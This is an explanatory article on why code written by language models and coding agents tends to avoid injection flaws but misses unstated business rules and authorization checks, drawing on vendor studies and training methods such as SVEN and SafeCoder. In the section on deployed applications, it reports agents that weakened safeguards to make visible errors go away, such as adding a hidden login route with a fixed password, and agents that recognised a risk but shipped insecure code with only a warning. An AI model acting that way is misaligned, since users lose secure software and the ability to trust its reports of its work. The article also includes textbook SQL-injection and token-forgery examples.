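# Why code written by language models can avoid severe security and data-loss defects and still not do what the user wanted

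## General safety rules and the user's own requirements

Code-generating language models turn a description in ordinary language into source code. They are large language models, which learn to predict what comes next from very large collections of text, including a good deal of code. Programmers and people who cannot program both use them through products such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In the simplest products, the model proposes code and a person decides whether to keep it. In a coding agent, the model edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. In both cases, someone has to explain what the program should do, and hardly anyone explains it completely.

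One hypothesis about the result is that the models apply well-known protections, such as safe database queries, without anyone asking for them, yet build the wrong behaviour where the user left a requirement out. That is three claims in one:

- Generated code has few severe security flaws.
- Generated code has few data-loss defects.
- Generated code often misses the intended behaviour, which means what the user wants the program to do, whether or not the user wrote it down.

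Any of these claims can be false while the other two are true, and the evidence on security flaws is mixed. "Few" also needs a comparison. Saying that models leave fewer security flaws than human programmers do is a much stronger claim than saying that they leave fewer security flaws than functional mistakes in the same programs, since a program with more functional mistakes can still have many security flaws. Data loss covers two different events. A generated program can lose records when it runs, for instance by crashing halfway through an update. A coding agent can also delete a user's files while it is still working on the program, which developers can train agents to avoid.

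### One request, two refunds

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a language model to "let customers cancel an order and get a refund". A competent programmer who knew nothing about the shop would still require the customer to be logged in. The order number comes from the customer's browser, where an attacker can change it, so the code must pass it to the database as a plain value and never as part of the command. Otherwise an attacker could replace the number with text that rewrites the command, a flaw called SQL injection. The programmer would also put the cancellation and the refund record in one transaction, so that the database saves either both changes or neither. Without it, a crash between the two steps could leave the order cancelled and no refund recorded.

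In Python, all of that fits in a few lines:

```python
def cancel_order(user, order_id):
    require_login(user)
    with db.transaction():
        order = db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s FOR UPDATE",
            (order_id, user.id))
        if order is None or order.cancelled:
            raise NotAllowed()
        items = db.fetch_all(
            "SELECT price, shipped FROM items WHERE order_id = %s", (order_id,))
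        db.execute("UPDATE orders SET cancelled = TRUE WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
        db.execute("INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (%s, %s)",
                   (order_id, refund_amount(order, items)))
```

Each `%s` is a placeholder for a value, which keeps the customer's input out of the command. `FOR UPDATE` locks the order so that a double click cannot produce two refunds. These are general requirements that apply to almost any program of this sort, whoever owns it.

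What remains is the function `refund_amount`, and here are two ways to write it:

```python
# Program A
def refund_amount(order, items):
    return order.total_paid

# Program B
def refund_amount(order, items):
    return sum(item.price for item in items if not item.shipped)
```

A customer buys a $40 kettle and a $60 lamp, pays $10 for shipping, and cancels the order after only the kettle has shipped. Program A refunds the full $110, while program B refunds only the $60 for the lamp. If nothing had shipped, A would still refund $110 and B would refund $100, because B keeps the shipping fee.

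Both programs let customers cancel an order and get a refund. A shop that promises a full refund until the parcel arrives needs A, while one that considers a sale final once the goods ship needs something like B. Only the owner can say how to handle partly shipped orders and shipping fees, how long after purchase a customer may cancel, and whether refunds are in cash or store credit. These are project-specific requirements, which can come only from the particular user, business or codebase.

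A request is underspecified when several programs satisfy it but behave differently in ways the user cares about. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the words, whereas underspecification depends on what other information is available. The shop owner's sentence might be adequate in a repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project) that already contains a written refund policy, but in an empty folder it leaves almost everything undecided.

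When a request leaves a requirement open, the model may fill the gap itself instead of asking what is missing. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) call this risk "assumption injection" in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They note that a prompt leads almost directly to running code, which removes the stage at which people used to negotiate such points. Their template for a complete specification shows how much a one-line request omits. It includes invariants (total refunds never exceed what the customer paid), prohibited behaviour (no refunds on engraved goods), edge cases (half the order is still in transit) and tie-breaking rules (which payment method to refund first when the customer paid partly with a gift card). The examples in brackets are from the shop, not the paper, but any shop would have similar requirements.

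Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *BeSpec* that a capable model can correctly implement the wrong intent. In their example, a user asks for a "copy" of a nested object, meaning one that duplicates everything inside it, and the model writes code that duplicates only the top level. Better planning and more rounds of repair do not help, because the model is still working towards its own reading of the request. Asking again may not expose the problem either, if repeated samples all behave the same way (researchers call this semantic collapse).

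In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) represent the user's intent as a set *U*, which contains every program in some programming language that the user would accept. A program *p* is correct exactly when *p* ∈ *U*. Once somebody has turned the request into a formal specification, the programs that satisfy it form another set, *S*. If the user described the task well, *U* ⊆ *S*, but the two sets need not be equal, and the programs in *S* that lie outside *U* do what the user wrote but not what the user wanted. Their example is the request "create a file at /some/path", which doesn't specify the file's contents, owner or permissions. No computer can test whether a program is in *U*, because *U* exists only in the user's head, and a user who cannot read the programming language cannot test it either.

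A further set, *G*, which is not in the paper, contains the programs that meet the general requirements. Under the hypothesis, generated programs would mostly fall inside both *G* and *S*, but often outside *U*. Most users want their programs to meet the general requirements, even if they have never heard of SQL injection, so these requirements are also part of the intended behaviour, and nearly all users share them.

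### What training can supply

A model can follow general safety rules but get the user's own requirements wrong partly because the public code it learns from is full of safe queries but doesn't include this shop's refund policy.

Training begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that the model takes a text *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ and estimates the probability of the next token, P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all positions. The training data comes largely from public repositories. One open collection, The Stack v2, holds roughly 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages.

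This objective does not distinguish good code from bad. A query that inserts the customer's input directly into the command is as valid a training example as a safe one, and public code has plenty of both. The survey therefore treats insecure code as the default output of a model that has had only this first stage of training. So the frequency of safe patterns is not enough on its own to support the hypothesis. If models do apply general protections unprompted, much of the reason is probably the later stages of training.

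The next stage, post-training, uses chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of a request and a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The check is often a set of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of a program and compare the result with an expected one.

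Developers can introduce secure-coding material at each of these stages. Before the first stage, they can use pattern rules or classifiers to remove files with known dangerous constructions. For fine-tuning, they can collect pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from real security patches or have a stronger model write them. They can also show the model two answers to the same request and mark the secure one as preferable. In reinforcement learning, they can run a security scanner on each program and reduce the reward for every flaw it finds, with larger reductions for severe flaws.

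General requirements are convenient to teach because examples from one program apply to others. A model can learn from a repaired query on a hotel booking site how to write a safe query for an online shop. Code from ten thousand other shops can also help it guess how to handle shipping fees, but that code only shows what shops usually do, which may not be what this shop's owner wants.

The way developers prepare tasks for reinforcement learning does little to close the gap. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team, describes training tasks that each consist of a description, a repository that runs, and tests. A solution counts as correct if and only if it passes all the tests. The team takes its tasks mainly from changes that real projects have already accepted. Because the original descriptions of those changes are often vague or assume knowledge of the project,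 the team generates new ones from the accepted solution and its tests, then removes any task whose description is still underspecified. *CodeMidas* (2026) goes further by starting from finished code alone. Software agents explore what an existing program does, write a specification of it, and build tests by running the original. This pipeline produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases.

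Writing task descriptions to cover what the tests check is sensible, because a test whose answer nobody could infer from the description would penalize the model at random. But it means that a person or program has seen the solution before writing the description, and a shop owner with a new shop has no accepted solution to consult. A model trained on such tasks probably becomes good at meeting stated requirements but gets little practice at noticing unstated ones. Habits such as searching the repository for a policy or asking the user could carry over between projects, and the KwaiKAT team does at least score how well its model explores a repository and follows its conventions.

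### Who knows the right answer

Checking runs into the same asymmetry as teaching. Researchers mostly judge generated code by functional correctness, that is, whether code does what its specification asks, and in practice they measure it by running tests. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all tests. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass, then

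pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%.

The score is only as informative as the tests. If the tests for the refund feature check only that the order ends up cancelled and that a refund exists, programs A and B both pass. A fails if a test also checks that the refund for the kettle-and-lamp order is $60, but someone has to write that amount into the test.

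Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys attempts to automate one. A tool can recognise some "obvious" faults, such as a crash, without knowing what the program is for; the survey calls this an implicit oracle. When no automatic method is adequate, the right answer has to come from a person who knows the informal expectations and the domain. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology point out that implicit oracles only cover facts that are true of all programs, and that most bugs do not show up as crashes. Having a model write the expected answers does not easily solve the problem, since, as Xu and colleagues observe, working out the correct output for a non-trivial test can be nearly as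 hard as solving the task.

Static analysis, which checks source code for known bad patterns without running it, is the main tool for finding security flaws at scale. Someone can write a rule for SQL injection once and run it over millions of programs. The rule would give the same result for programs A and B, because the lines in which they differ contain no bad pattern. The test that expects $60 catches the mistake, but it is useless to any shop with a different policy.

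This limitation applies to business-logic flaws, which breach a rule of the application itself, for example by accepting an order for minus three items. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. According to its *CWE Grouping* on business-logic errors, deciding whether such behaviour is a flaw or legitimate requires domain knowledge or "business rules". MITRE adds that automatic code analysis may well miss these flaws because the operations involved produce no clear error. The web-security foundation OWASP is blunter in *Business logic vulnerability*: "If you don't understand the business, you can't see business logic flaws." One of its examples is a company where a person should review every transaction above $2,000 but nobody does.

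### Authorization belongs to both kinds

Whether a program is secure depends partly on what its owner wants. Suppose the shop's rule is that nobody gets money back for goods already in the post. Under that rule, a customer of Program A can order a kettle, wait until it ships, cancel, and keep both the kettle and the $40. The program misses a requirement and also has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids. The code is the same as before, and only the owner's policy has changed. OWASP considers business-logic flaws like this one far less common than the standard ones but often the most critical in their consequences. This weakens any claim of "few severe security flaws" that rests on a scanner's count.

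General safety rules and the user's own requirements overlap most in authorization, which governs who may see or do what. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the catalogue entry for missing authorization, opens its examples with a function that looks up employee records. The function builds its query in a way that prevents injection, but it never checks whether the person asking has a right to the records, so an attacker can request them.

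Some authorization rules are general. Almost every shop wants to stop one customer from cancelling another's order, and the condition on `customer_id` in the code above does so without any instruction from the owner. But no training set contains a particular shop's rules on whether a support agent may cancel on a customer's behalf, or whether a new employee may refund $900 without a manager. A missing check may even be deliberate, since some functions are meant to be open to everyone. MITRE rates automated static analysis as "Limited" for finding missing authorization checks, both because tools can't tell when an omission is deliberate and because they have difficulty with custom authorization schemes. Even if a tool finds every unprotected function, a person still has to judge which ones violate the business logic. Two researchers can therefore examine the same generated program and disagree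 about the hypothesis, if one counts the unapproved $900 refund as a severe security flaw and the other as a requirement the user forgot to mention.

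## Web applications built by coding agents: few injection flaws, many broken rules

Much of the evidence on the security of generated web code comes from Tenzai, Theori, Veracode and Invicti, four companies that sell security products. Three of them examined whole applications and found few injection flaws, such as SQL injection. This finding is somewhat more credible because the companies have a commercial reason to find flaws.

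In December 2025 Tenzai had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) build the same three applications: a shopping site, a forum and a file server. Every agent received identical prompts, which described the features and the technologies to use but included no security guidelines. According to Tenzai's talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), the researchers ran three static-analysis tools, let AI agents attack the running applications, and had people verify every finding. They counted 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications (the later abstract gives 70).

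None of the 15 contained an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model and hardly looking at the code.)

The agents did much worse at enforcing the shop's rules. The prompt didn't state that order quantities must be positive, and four of the five agents wrote code that accepted negative orders. Three let sellers list products at negative prices. The breakdown below comes mostly from *Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders* on the blog xhack-net, which summarizes "Bad Vibes", the January 2026 post of the results by Tenzai's researcher Ori David. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* adds that Devin and Codex, like Claude Code, produced severe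 flaws.

| Agent | Vulnerabilities | Critical flaws | Accepted negative orders | Accepted negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16 | Most of the five | Yes | No |
| Devin | 14 | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | 13 | Some | No | No |
| Cursor | 13 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Replit | 13 | None | Yes | Yes |

Three applications per agent are too few to rank the agents, and David told The Information that "we don't really have a winner". Codex was the only agent to reject both negative orders and negative prices. But its shop checked who owned an order only when the user had the role "shopper", so anyone with a different role could read everybody's orders.

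Claude Code's function for deleting a product shows the hypothesis in miniature. 21CTO reproduces the original in PHP, and in Python it amounts to this:

```python
if user is not None:
    if user.role != "admin" and product.seller_id != user.id:
        raise NotAllowed()
db.execute("DELETE FROM products WHERE id = %s", (product.id,))
```

The last line is safe from SQL injection, but a visitor who has not logged in skips the ownership check and can delete any product in the shop. This is both a security flaw and a data-loss defect, and it breaks a rule that most shop owners wouldn't think to write down.

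Omissions in the prompt do not explain all of Tenzai's results. In the AppSec Day abstract, Tenzai reports that the agents managed basic authorization reasonably well but struggled as the rules grew more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". An agent that breaks a rule the user wrote down has failed to follow its specification.

### What a library can supply

SQL injection and cross-site scripting have something in common that negative orders lack: the standard tools already contain the defence. Here are two ways to look up a product by name:

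```python
# Unsafe: the visitor's input becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the input stays a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Someone who searches for `' OR '1'='1` turns the end of the unsafe command into `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. In the safe version, called a parameterised query, the database looks for a product named exactly that and finds none.

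Page-building libraries do the same job for cross-site scripting. In React, a widely used one, a programmer displays a customer's review like this:

```jsx
<p>{review.text}</p>
```

React treats whatever is inside the braces as plain text. If a review contains `<script>`, visitors see that text on the page and their browsers don't run it. This protection works even if the programmer has never heard of the attack, and it also covers code written by a model, as long as the model writes React in the usual way. Tenzai found that the agents' code often failed to sanitise input (remove or neutralise dangerous characters), but it used the frontend framework properly, which stopped the flaws from being exploitable.

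Compare two rules that have to come from somewhere else:

```python
def order_total(product, quantity):
    if quantity < 1:                              # a rule about orders
        raise NotAllowed()
    return product.price * quantity

def edit_board(user, board_id, changes):
    require_role(user, "manager")                 # is this user a manager?
    if board_id not in boards_managed_by(user):   # of this board?
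        raise NotAllowed()
    save(board_id, changes)
```

Without the check in `order_total`, an order for −3 kettles at $40 each comes to −$120, and the shop owes the customer money. Python raises no error, because −3 is a valid number. A validation library can enforce a minimum once someone declares one, but it can't distinguish an order quantity from a temperature or a stock correction, for which −3 may be right.

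The second function belongs to a message board application in which one user manages board X but not board Y. A framework can supply `require_role`, but only the application's own data records who manages which board, and the programmer has to remember to check this in every function that changes a board.

Only the board's owner can say who manages what, but everyone knows that shops don't sell negative quantities. The four agents that accepted such orders presumably knew this too. So the distinction between general and project-specific requirements doesn't predict Tenzai's results very well. A better predictor is whether the ordinary way of writing the code already includes the protection. xhack-net similarly credits the disappearance of injection flaws to twenty years of work on frameworks, not to smarter agents. Secure-coding training may have helped too, but Tenzai's test can't separate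 its effect from that of the frameworks.

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes closer to measuring what the framework contributes. Ong and Vikati had both agents build the same application, with logins, file uploads, search and admin controls, in FastAPI for Python and Next.js for JavaScript. They ran three sessions for each combination of agent and framework, 12 in total, then tested the results with attack scripts that had fixed pass conditions. On 25 tests of requirements stated in the prompts, the agents scored 92–96% in FastAPI but averaged 73–75% in Next.js, where scores also varied considerably between runs. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap to six tests of behavior that FastAPI's built-in components provide.

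They attribute the rest to weaker code the agents wrote themselves when those components were missing. In Next.js, for example, Claude Code had to set up the file-upload check itself, and in two of three sessions the finished application accepted `.exe` files although the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON. Three repetitions are not many, but the same agents with the same prompts produced clearly less safe applications in the framework that provided fewer built-in components.

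### Small new applications and one large old one

Theori's automated testing platform, Xint, scanned more codebases than Tenzai did and used newer models. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026) covers 28 codebases. Five Anthropic and OpenAI models wrote 27 of them, all small applications, from scratch. Some were link shorteners built from a careful specification, and others were message boards built from a request for "a simple board". The 28th was Gnuboard7, a large content-management system. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, it began as an older PHP program, which Xint moved to the Laravel and React frameworks and asked an AI to harden against attack.

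The scans produced 8,827 raw alerts. Removing duplicates reduced these to 513, and validation reduced them to 434. Xint reports that injection "barely showed up" and that the models usually added the right ownership check in simple cases. It had expected applications full of injection flaws and missing ownership checks.

That summary fits only the small applications. Xint's chart prints the split for some classes of flaw and only a total for others, but the totals for the two groups fix the missing numbers:

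| Class of flaw | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 |
| Authorization | 22 | 66 |
| Injection, all types | 3 | 41 |
| All validated findings | 196 | 238 |

Injection therefore makes up under 2% of the findings in the small applications and about 17% in the large one. The share of authorization flaws rises from 11% to 28%. Xint attributes this rise to the size of the application. In a small one, checking whether a post belongs to the current user takes one line in one place. In a large one, the rule spans hundreds of endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests) and depends on who is asking and for what, so a few places are always missed.

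This is plausible, and Xint labels it a hypothesis. But besides being larger than the other 27 applications, Gnuboard7 was originally built entirely by humans, according to Leano (2026) in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?*, so some of its injection flaws may have survived from the old code or come from the conversion. The percentages are also shares of findings, not rates. The small applications averaged less than one authorization flaw each, and the 11% is low partly because they had so many resource-exhaustion flaws, such as endpoints with no limit on how much data a visitor can request.

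Xint also discloses that only three or four projects came from each OpenAI model, that OpenAI's models built only the message board, and that the study includes no human-written code for comparison. It is less clear about how it validated the findings. It writes in the method section that it proved all 434 exploitable, but in the caveats that it checked them against the source code and did not run them as live attacks.

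### Why single functions fail where whole applications pass

Veracode's results look much worse than Tenzai's. Veracode has tested more than 100 models on 80 small tasks, and its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) found that the models introduced a known vulnerability in 45% of the tasks. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found nearly the same rate, 44%. GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 models new to that edition, still failed about a third of the tasks.

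Each task is a single function with a piece missing and a comment that describes what the piece should do, for instance fetching a user's record from a database. The model fills the gap, and Veracode's static-analysis tool checks the result. The researchers chose four weaknesses for which the same comment allows both a safe and an unsafe solution. The average pass rates in 2026 were:

- insecure cryptographic algorithms: 87%
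- SQL injection: 83%
- cross-site scripting: 15%
- log injection: 12%

In log injection, an attacker puts a line break into something like a user name and so adds a false entry to the program's log. (The four rates average 49% and not the 56% that Veracode gives as its overall pass rate, so it presumably calculated them over a different set of models.)

The low score on cross-site scripting seems to contradict Tenzai's finding of no such flaw in 15 applications. Consider a function of the kind that a static-analysis tool would flag:

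```python
def greeting(name):
    return "<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"
```

If `name` comes from a visitor and the page displays the result as HTML, the visitor can insert a script. An agent building a whole application would rarely write this function, because it would write `<p>Hello, {name}</p>` in React, which treats the name as text. The React code contains no more precautions than the Python code. React applies the protection when it puts the text on the page, and Veracode's task isolates the function from that step.

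Adding protection everywhere can also cause errors. If both this function and the framework replace special characters, a customer called "Smith & Sons" appears on the page as "Smith &amp;amp; Sons". A programmer has to know which values come from outside and which of them other code has already made safe. Veracode's researchers acknowledge that a model may be unable to work out which variables need sanitising, and doubt that even a large amount of surrounding code would be enough. A similar argument probably applies to log injection, since a logging library that stores each entry as structured data will encode the line break. But Tenzai's headline result doesn't cover log injection, so whole applications may well contain it.

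Frameworks explain less of the difference on SQL injection, where the model can write the safe version in the query line itself, and models still got 17% of the tasks wrong. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes another difference, which is that it tested raw models without the tools and guardrails they have in a product. A coding agent has instructions from its developer and can reread its own work.

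Even so, Veracode's figures are evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers left out flaws that can be fixed only by knowing something about the application, such as which file paths are legitimate, because a model could not know this. The 44% therefore consists entirely of failures to apply a general requirement without being asked. The same models may produce safe applications when a framework prevents these flaws, but that safety comes from the model and framework together, so it is lost when someone uses the model to write a script without a framework.

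### General rules that agents still break

Hardcoded secrets are the clearest counterexample in the complete applications. A secret is a password or key that a program needs to run, and it is hardcoded when it is written in the source code, where anyone with the code can read it. No owner wants this in any kind of software, yet secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings in Xint's small applications, more than any other class. Authorization accounted for two.

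Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports on 20,656 applications that a researcher generated with a range of models, asking for "production-ready" code. The researcher found far less SQL injection and cross-site scripting than expected, but 1,182 of the applications, nearly 6%, contained the same secret, `supersecretkey`. Each model tended to repeat its own set of secrets. A restaurant-ordering application generated by GPT-5 used the key `supersecretjwt` to sign the token that a browser sends after login, which records the user's role. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed "customer" to "admin" in the token, signed it with the guessed key, and got into the admin dashboard.

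Invicti and Xint both suspect the training data is the cause. Introductory examples for web frameworks often include a placeholder key so that beginners can start the program at once, and the program runs just as well with it as with a proper key. If they are right, both the good and the bad results arise because the model reproduces customary code, which is safe for database queries but unsafe for keys. Ong and Vikati's sessions fit this explanation. Their prompts told the agents to keep the signing key outside the code and to make the program refuse to start without it, and their scanners found no hardcoded secrets in any of the 12 sessions.

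All five of Tenzai's agents introduced a server-side request forgery flaw. The task was to show a preview of any link that a user posts, so the server has to fetch the linked page. An attacker can post a link to an address inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach, and the server will fetch the internal page for them. Tenzai's own attacking agent used the flaw to map internal services.

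Hardly any owner would want a link preview to do that, so the rule is about as general as the one against SQL injection, but it has no equally simple fix. The usual function for fetching a page will fetch any page, so the programmer has to add a check that rejects internal addresses, including those that a harmless-looking link redirects to. It is hard for a library to forbid internal addresses by default because a few applications need to reach them.

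The agents also left out entire kinds of protection. Only one of Tenzai's 15 applications limited login attempts, and Tenzai's agent got around the limit by faking the header that shows where a request comes from. None of the 15 had working protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Ong and Vikati ran eight further tests for protections that nobody had requested. In all 12 sessions, the agents blocked file names that would reach outside the upload folder and avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts, but they never limited login attempts or set standard security headers, which make browsers refuse certain risky behaviour.

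Asking the agent for security measures seems to help. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) generated six applications twice with the same agent, once from a plain prompt and once with a list of security requirements appended. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws and the others 24, none of them rated high or critical. Since Andročec generated each version only once, the size of the difference is uncertain.

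Automated scanners are an unreliable guide to these flaws. Invicti's researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts from static-analysis tools and found that only a handful were real. Ong and Vikati's scanners found nothing in code that later failed their attack scripts.

### Applications that people have put online

An application built in a few steps for a test has had little time to develop flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead studied applications that people had built with Claude Code or Lovable and put on the public internet. Their results, in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, are the main evidence against the claim that generated applications have few severe flaws.

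The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by two AI coding tools and kept projects in which an AI had written at least 90% of both the code and the recorded changes. They drew a random sample of 200 from the web applications that were online. AI agents audited each application four times, and two of the researchers then reviewed every candidate flaw that passed an automatic check. A flaw counted only if both judged it exploitable. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one.

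Deng and colleagues found injection flaws in 54% of the applications, while Tenzai found no SQL injection or cross-site scripting in its 15. Deng and colleagues use a broader category, which also includes operating system command injection, for example, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. In one of their examples, an application writes a response from an outside service straight into the page with `document.write`, an old browser function that does no escaping and so bypasses the safe default.

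Missing or incomplete access checks were even more common, appearing in 64% of the applications. The researchers also traced the cause of each flaw and attributed 658 (55%) to "hidden security rules", which are requirements necessary for safety but absent from the request. Their examples are hashing passwords before storing them, validating input, and enforcing checks on the server. According to the hypothesis, models should meet general requirements like these without being asked.

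Some of the other causes arise only as a project develops. In 110 cases, the agent applied a protection in one part of the code and not in another. In one application, new endpoints checked for valid access keys while 11 older ones stayed open. In 100 cases, the agent fixed a visible error by weakening a safeguard, for example by adding a hidden login route with a fixed password because the real login was failing. A test that ends when the first version is finished will miss most of these problems. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a smaller experiment in which three agents built two applications feature by feature, and 26 of the 30 proposed changes contained at least one vulnerability. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* also reports that much of the working code for features added to existing projects is insecure.

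Deng and colleagues sampled only open-source projects on GitHub, many probably by people with little experience, and had no comparable set of human-written applications. Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line, from 0.85 per thousand lines in the smallest group to 0.22 in the largest. This does not fit well with Xint's suggestion that security breaks down as an application grows.

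The researchers also tested whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert prompt, the mid-range model GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 26% of runs, and the more capable GPT-5.6-Sol did no better. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" lowered the rate to 11%. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security.

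That last result suggests that longer requests alone may not close the gap, because more detail about the features can make an agent worse at meeting requirements that nobody mentions. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

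## Training and prompting models to write secure code

A framework can make a page safe without the model's help, but the model still has to write the database query. The model assigns a probability to the safe and unsafe versions where they diverge, and training can shift those probabilities. Researchers have published two main ways to shift them. The earlier one trains the model on pairs of flawed and repaired programs, and the later one rewards it for writing programs that pass a security check.

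### Learning from repaired code

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced a method called SVEN. They went through existing collections of security repairs from GitHub by hand and kept 803 pairs of functions in C, C++ and Python, each consisting of the function before and after the repair. The core of one pair looks like this:

```python
# Before the repair
content = await self.content
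return markdown(content) if content else ''

# After the repair
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
return markdown(content) if content else ''
```

The call to `markupsafe.escape` prevents cross-site scripting by making any script in the content harmless. The `return` line is the same in both versions. He and Vechev observed that only the changed code determines whether such a program is secure, so they gave each token a mask *m*ₜ, which is 1 if the repair changed the token and 0 otherwise.

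SVEN leaves the model's own parameters alone. It learns two "prefixes", short sequences of numbers that go into the model ahead of the user's prompt. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code, which is useful for testing. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L_LM = −Σ *m*ₜ · log P(*x*ₜ | *c*)

L_CT = −Σ *m*ₜ · log [ P(*x*ₜ | *c*) / (P(*x*ₜ | *c*) + P(*x*ₜ | *c′*)) ]

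L_KL = Σ (1 − *m*ₜ) · KL( P(· | *c*) ‖ P(·) )

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *c* is the prefix that matches the program (secure or vulnerable), and *c′* is the opposite prefix. Every probability also depends on the text before position *t*. The first term makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix. The second is small when those tokens are much more likely under the matching prefix than under the opposite one. The third applies only to unchanged tokens. It penalizes changes that the prefix causes in the model's ordinary predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

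The full loss is L_LM + *w*_CT · L_CT + *w*_KL · L_KL, and the two weights set the balance between security and functional correctness. He and Vechev found that, for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, raising *w*_CT above 4 badly damaged functional correctness, while raising *w*_KL above 1.6 weakened the effect on security.

At the weights He and Vechev chose, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. The "vulnerable" prefix lowered it to 36.8%. They measured function with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. Pass@100 hardly changed, but pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. They consider such losses acceptable, although the model solved about a sixth fewer problems at the first attempt.

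The same group at ETH Zurich then added security to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to carry out requests. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, SafeCoder. They searched more than 145 million recorded changes on GitHub for likely security repairs, ran the static-analysis tool CodeQL on the code before and after each one, and ended up with 465 before-and-after pairs. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 types of weakness. They told GPT-4 to write a request for each new pair, describing what both programs do without mentioning security.

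One of these requests is for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The two answers differ in a single number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable: the key is too short
```

SafeCoder applies one loss to the secure program and another to the vulnerable one:

L_sec = −Σ *m*ₜ · log P(secure token *t*)

L_vul = −Σ *m*ₜ · log(1 − P(vulnerable token *t*))

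Suppose the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6 after `bits=`, and each number is one token. With natural logarithms, L_sec is −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 and L_vul is −log(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.92, for a total of 2.12. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the total falls to about 0.16. Every other token in the two programs has a mask of 0, so it adds nothing to either loss.

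To preserve a model's ability on ordinary tasks, SafeCoder mixes the security examples with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary requests and answers. With this training, 91.2% of CodeLlama-7B's programs were secure, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction tuning alone, while its pass@1 on HumanEval was 35.9% instead of 36.8%. The share of secure programs also reached about 90% in the other five models.

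But the improvement was mostly limited to the types of weakness covered in training. He and colleagues tested four models on other types, and only one clearly improved, from 57.7% to 67.4%. SVEN did somewhat better on unfamiliar weaknesses, rising from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of 13. So these models seem to have learned to fix particular weaknesses more than to write secure code in general.

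### Rewarding programs that pass a security check

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the code a model writes, but not a repaired version of every program. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with explicit teaching of security rules.

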